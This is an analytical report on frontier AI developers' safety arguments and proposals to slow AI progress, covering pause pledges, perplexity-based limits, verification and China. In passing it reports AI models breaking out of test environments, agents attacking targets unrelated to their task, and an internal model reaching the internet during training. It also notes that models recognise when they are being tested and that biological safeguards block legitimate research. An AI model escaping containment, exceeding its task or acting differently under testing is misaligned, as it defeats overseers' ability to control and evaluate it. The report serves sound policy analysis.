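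Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses and the rest keep going. His argument follows from the formula, since a pause lowers Anthropic's chance of winning. But it weakens the claim that Anthropic is the careful builder, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are ahead or close behind, and Anthropic now says the promise makes no sense in those conditions. The company can still pause voluntarily, as it did with new releases in November.

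The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, made the change central to a public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include Nobel laureates as well as the physicist Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

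Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. The charge about the pause commitment is much easier to confirm because Anthropic published both versions of its policy.

The statement holds Anthropic to its own promises and doesn't compare it with its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, made that comparison in July. It ranked Anthropic first of nine developers but gave it only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic can therefore be the most careful of the leading developers without being careful enough.

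### Safety research on frontier models

Anthropic's third argument, made in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), is that safety researchers need access to frontier models because some dangers appear only in very capable models and methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. Anthropic's experience supports both premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a safety test, which researchers could hardly have studied in a model too weak to notice. A training method that Anthropic's agents developed on small models brought no measurable gain on a production model.

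But researchers only need access to a frontier model, and they can have that without anyone building the next one. Anthropic could stop training larger models for six months and its researchers would still have Claude Fable 5.2 to study. Outside researchers can also use open-weight models, which are only months behind the best models. Building the next model also adds danger, since models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

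A better version of the argument is that someone will soon build the next model, and a careful company should find its dangers first. Mythos is a good example, because companies had several months to fix security flaws before similar models became widely available. This version depends on the claim that others will build the model anyway. It also implies that a company should use much of its lead for safety work, but in Anthropic's sample week such work got only about 6% of the computing power for AI research.

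### AI that helps to align stronger AI

Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need to work with AI systems to make enough progress on it. They expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, which would leave unaided safety researchers behind. In the most convincing version of this plan, people use a model they can still check to help align a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process with each generation.

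One difficulty is that AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up capability research. Suppose that, without AI's help, dangerous systems are six years away and the methods to control them are nine years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, the dangerous systems arrive in two years and the methods in three. The methods are still late, and governments have four fewer years to prepare. AI would have to speed up safety research at least 1.5 times as much as capability research for the methods to arrive in time.

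Automation may well speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because agents work best on problems with a reliable score, and few alignment problems have one. Mistakes can also build up over generations of models. If each model has a 95% chance of aligning the next, and nobody catches the failures, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Developers could respond by assigning far more of their AI researchers to safety and slowing capability work when safety falls behind. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help coordinate such a slowdown. The argument for automating all AI research is reasonable under those conditions, but otherwise it supports automating only safety research.

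### Wide access and concentrated power

OpenAI also argues in its plan that everyone should have access to advanced AI, because the future will be safer if many people hold power. Altman and Pachocki say that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that people with AI can help build defences against the harms of AI. They compare these defences to the seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars safer.

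Amodei's main objection is that a "genius in everyone's pocket" would also help people who want to do harm. Few people with the skill to make a biological weapon want to use one. Most people who would use one lack the skill, but AI could give it to them. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. Among a billion users, that is 100 people, and safeguards that stopped 99 of them would still leave one. Better defences could reduce the damage, but Amodei thinks biological attacks are especially hard to defend against.

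Another objection is that giving people access to AI doesn't give them control over it. OpenAI's users can't decide what it builds next, and the company can raise prices, withdraw a model or keep its best ones for itself. The French developer Mistral told Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Publishing a model's weights would give people lasting control but would reduce safety.

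Wide access also does little to limit a government that has AI weapons. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Amodei warns that an automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons within the US and putting them under legal oversight elsewhere.

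He also suggests a narrower right of access. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would address one imbalance of power without making the strongest models available for every purpose.

### Money, marketing and regulation

Developers also have a commercial reason to build. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, citing the amended filing, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly.

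Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument holds for preventing a model from deleting a customer's files, but it is weaker for Anthropic's biological safeguards, which Amodei says block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their looser rules.

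Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* argues that frightening descriptions make the technology look powerful to investors and let the companies sell the remedy. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of human extinction distracts from present harms such as military use (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Others see the warnings as an attempt to hold back competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic wants restrictions on open-weight models because it sells closed ones.

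Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs better marketing and says people are worried because the risks are real. His June proposal would also let the US government block Anthropic's own models, an unusual request for a company. But the rules could still favour Anthropic. Mandatory testing would take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's, and an order to withdraw a model works much better against a closed model than against one people have already downloaded.

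A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, so the commercial motive doesn't refute any of the five arguments. The motive is, however, a reason to give more weight to what companies do at their own expense. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such a warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than delaying a profitable model would be.

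Anthropic could afford a longer delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Mowshowitz notes, and the share sale brought the total to more than $210 billion. If it paid its $895 billion of commitments evenly over ten years, that money would cover more than two years of payments with no revenue, and it would still earn revenue from its existing models during a pause. The greater commercial danger is that a competitor would release a better model in the meantime and take its customers.

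## Proposals to limit the pace of development

Most developers' proposals for slowing down depend on rivals doing the same, so that no company loses customers by being careful. The idea is older than the present concern about self-improving AI. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), OpenAI's leaders suggested an annual cap on the most powerful AI in May 2023, along with an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. They did not want to stop altogether; Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

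### From a conditional offer to a draft law

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. Also in June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", but they didn't explain how anyone would decide when it was needed.

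On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

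Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models show the behaviour that researchers need to study. The models of 2023 were too weak to show it, so he thinks a pause then would have achieved little.

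His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Altman promised the same access for evaluators, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Hassabis also supported the call. LeCun rejected it four days later because he doesn't think language models can escape human control. Four subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that an agreement to slow down would hold back the products they pay for.

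On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The risk assessments would cover new training runs and internal use as well as public releases (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

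A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should eventually go.

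The two proposals differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside bodies to be able to block a model's training or release. Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their proposal doesn't specify a first limit, a verifier or a penalty.

### How perplexity works

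OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, is e^L, where L is the average prediction loss. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, meaning it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.9, the perplexity is about 6.7. This small improvement compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about 22,000 (e^10) times as high.

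Perplexity depends on the test text. Program code is full of repeated patterns, so a model usually predicts it better than it predicts a novel. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, uses the company's internal code as the test text and gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. These figures are not comparable with losses on other kinds of text, such as poems.

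Perplexity also depends on how software splits the text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a passage of 1,000 tokens a probability of e^−2,000. Its loss is 2.0 per token and its perplexity is 7.4. If a second model gives the same passage the same probability but its tokenizer splits the passage into 800 tokens, its loss is 2.5 per token and its perplexity is 12.2. The second score looks worse, although both models predicted the passage equally well.

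Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.5 per character. Developers would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data, so a neutral body would probably have to hold it in secret. Outsiders can't do such a check with OpenAI's current figures because they can't run another model on the company's code. thezvi also mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

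Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain loss in text prediction until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks soon become too easy, while better text prediction has kept bringing new abilities. He expects more new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He hasn't proposed a number for the first limit.

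Choosing that number would be difficult because no model can reach a loss of 0, and nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. If it were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same move would remove only 17%. Limits spaced evenly along the scale could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

Perplexity is also a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Language models overtook people at guessing the next token years ago, long before they could do most office work. Perplexity can rank similar models, but comparing their abilities with a person's would require other tests.

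### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

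His main objection is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's models differ even more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
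| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to evade. A developer could make the loss look worse with almost no downside and still end up with an equally strong model, for instance by saving some of its best data for a later stage of training.

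His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. On Anthropic's automated tests, models built on larger pretrained networks also behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores are weaker evidence because the larger models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

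OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied by 5 December, but the two companies' positions are closer than Kaplan's objections suggest. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and he proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan would add tests of finished models' abilities, tests of how well they evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. A rule that stopped a developer when any one of these measurements passed a limit would apply to o3 as well as GPT-4.5. The evasion problem is harder to fix because someone has to inspect the training itself.

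### What OpenAI's own limits did

OpenAI restricted its own training several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how limits work in practice. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. But one of the two models that broke out was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a limit on future products alone would not have covered it. OpenAI separately deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

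OpenAI later restricted training runs for Astra, but about 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models. The restriction therefore did little to slow the company's training as a whole, though it may have made OpenAI safer if the other models were weaker or easier to monitor. What researchers learn from one model can also help them improve the next. A limit meant to slow a developer would have to cover its total computing power or the abilities of all its models.

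The September pause was broader. Infobae reports that on 20 September a fault in the network filters let an internal model connect to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. Altman and Brockman say this had a "real competitive cost" and complain that they couldn't tell whether other companies were following comparable standards.

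### What a verifiable slowdown would need

A slowdown that rivals could trust would need a trigger that everyone accepts in advance, a way to detect violations, and someone with the authority to settle disputes.

The most familiar trigger is the computing power used in training, but it has become less reliable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he says a threshold at that level left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

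Lowering the threshold makes training runs harder to detect. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming a realistic 400 trillion operations a second per chip. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200, and far more companies have that many. Governments could track sales of advanced chips and inspect large data centres, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

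Embedded evaluators could provide this information. The nearest precedent is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, though METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on evidence it couldn't publish. A rival would be unlikely to accept a slowdown on those terms, but a regulator could read the full evidence and publish only the verdict.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January shows why evaluators would need to be involved early. The company says it is using the time to improve security and alignment. It has reassigned dozens of engineers from capability work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But no outsider saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can confirm the length of the delay. The October version of Anthropic's S-1 had already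 mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the company probably did postpone something. If companies had to file their training schedules with an evaluator in advance, anyone with access to the schedules could check how long a delay was.

The speed limit in Amodei's proposed law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

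The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is. If research went 25% faster with the new model than with the old one, the work researchers did with the old model during a 90-day wait would have taken 72 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 18 days. A 14-day wait would delay them by about three. If the new model made research three times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay them by 60 days. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI was improving gradually and a large one if self-improvement led to rapid progress, which is when people would most need the time.

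Someone would also have to decide what counts as building a successor. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day rule and itself decides which projects qualify. Some work is hard to classify. For example, a better method for finding faults in training environments makes models safer but also makes reinforcement learning more effective. An outside adjudicator would have to rule on such cases within days, before the wait ended.

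### China, enforcement and incumbents

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and he wants stricter export controls to lengthen that lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small, so the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. American companies might even try to lengthen the lead through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow. A law could prevent indefinite delay by stating in advance how many months of lead would be enough.

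China might also slow down if the US did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American advances. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. That would keep the gap roughly constant but would not slow research inside the American companies.

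Limits on American developers' computing power would reduce their lead over Chinese developers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. That is about half of the lead Americans have in practice, and two halvings would eliminate nearly all of it. These estimates are rough, and they could understate the lead if the new US limits on rented chips work, or overstate it if Chinese developers steal a leading model.

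A formal agreement with China would avoid this trade-off but would need inspections that both governments trusted. The two countries have so far taken a much smaller step, an incident-reporting hotline announced in September. It could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Enforcement is difficult within the US too. Voluntary standards don't bind a company that refuses to join, and the subscribers' lawsuit shows that companies that do join may face claims of illegal collusion. A law would solve both problems, since companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Passing one could take longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning, so he wants companies to set their own standards together in the meantime.

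Critics also suspect that a slowdown would benefit the companies asking for it. Infobae argues that a company loses sales if it slows down alone, but not if its competitors slow down too. OpenAI's revenue has barely grown in two months, and four of its computing contracts commit it to about $710 billion over several years. If nobody could release a much better model, OpenAI could earn money from its current models for longer, and customers would have less reason to switch.

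A limit on capability would also hurt the leaders, because companies below it could keep improving until they caught up. A developer three months ahead would lose its lead if it had to wait three months at the limit. McCandlish expects Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators carry a greater risk of protecting incumbents, because a new company could struggle to pay for them. Regulators could reduce that risk by applying these rules only to developers whose models approach the frontier, and by paying for the evaluators through a levy based on revenue.
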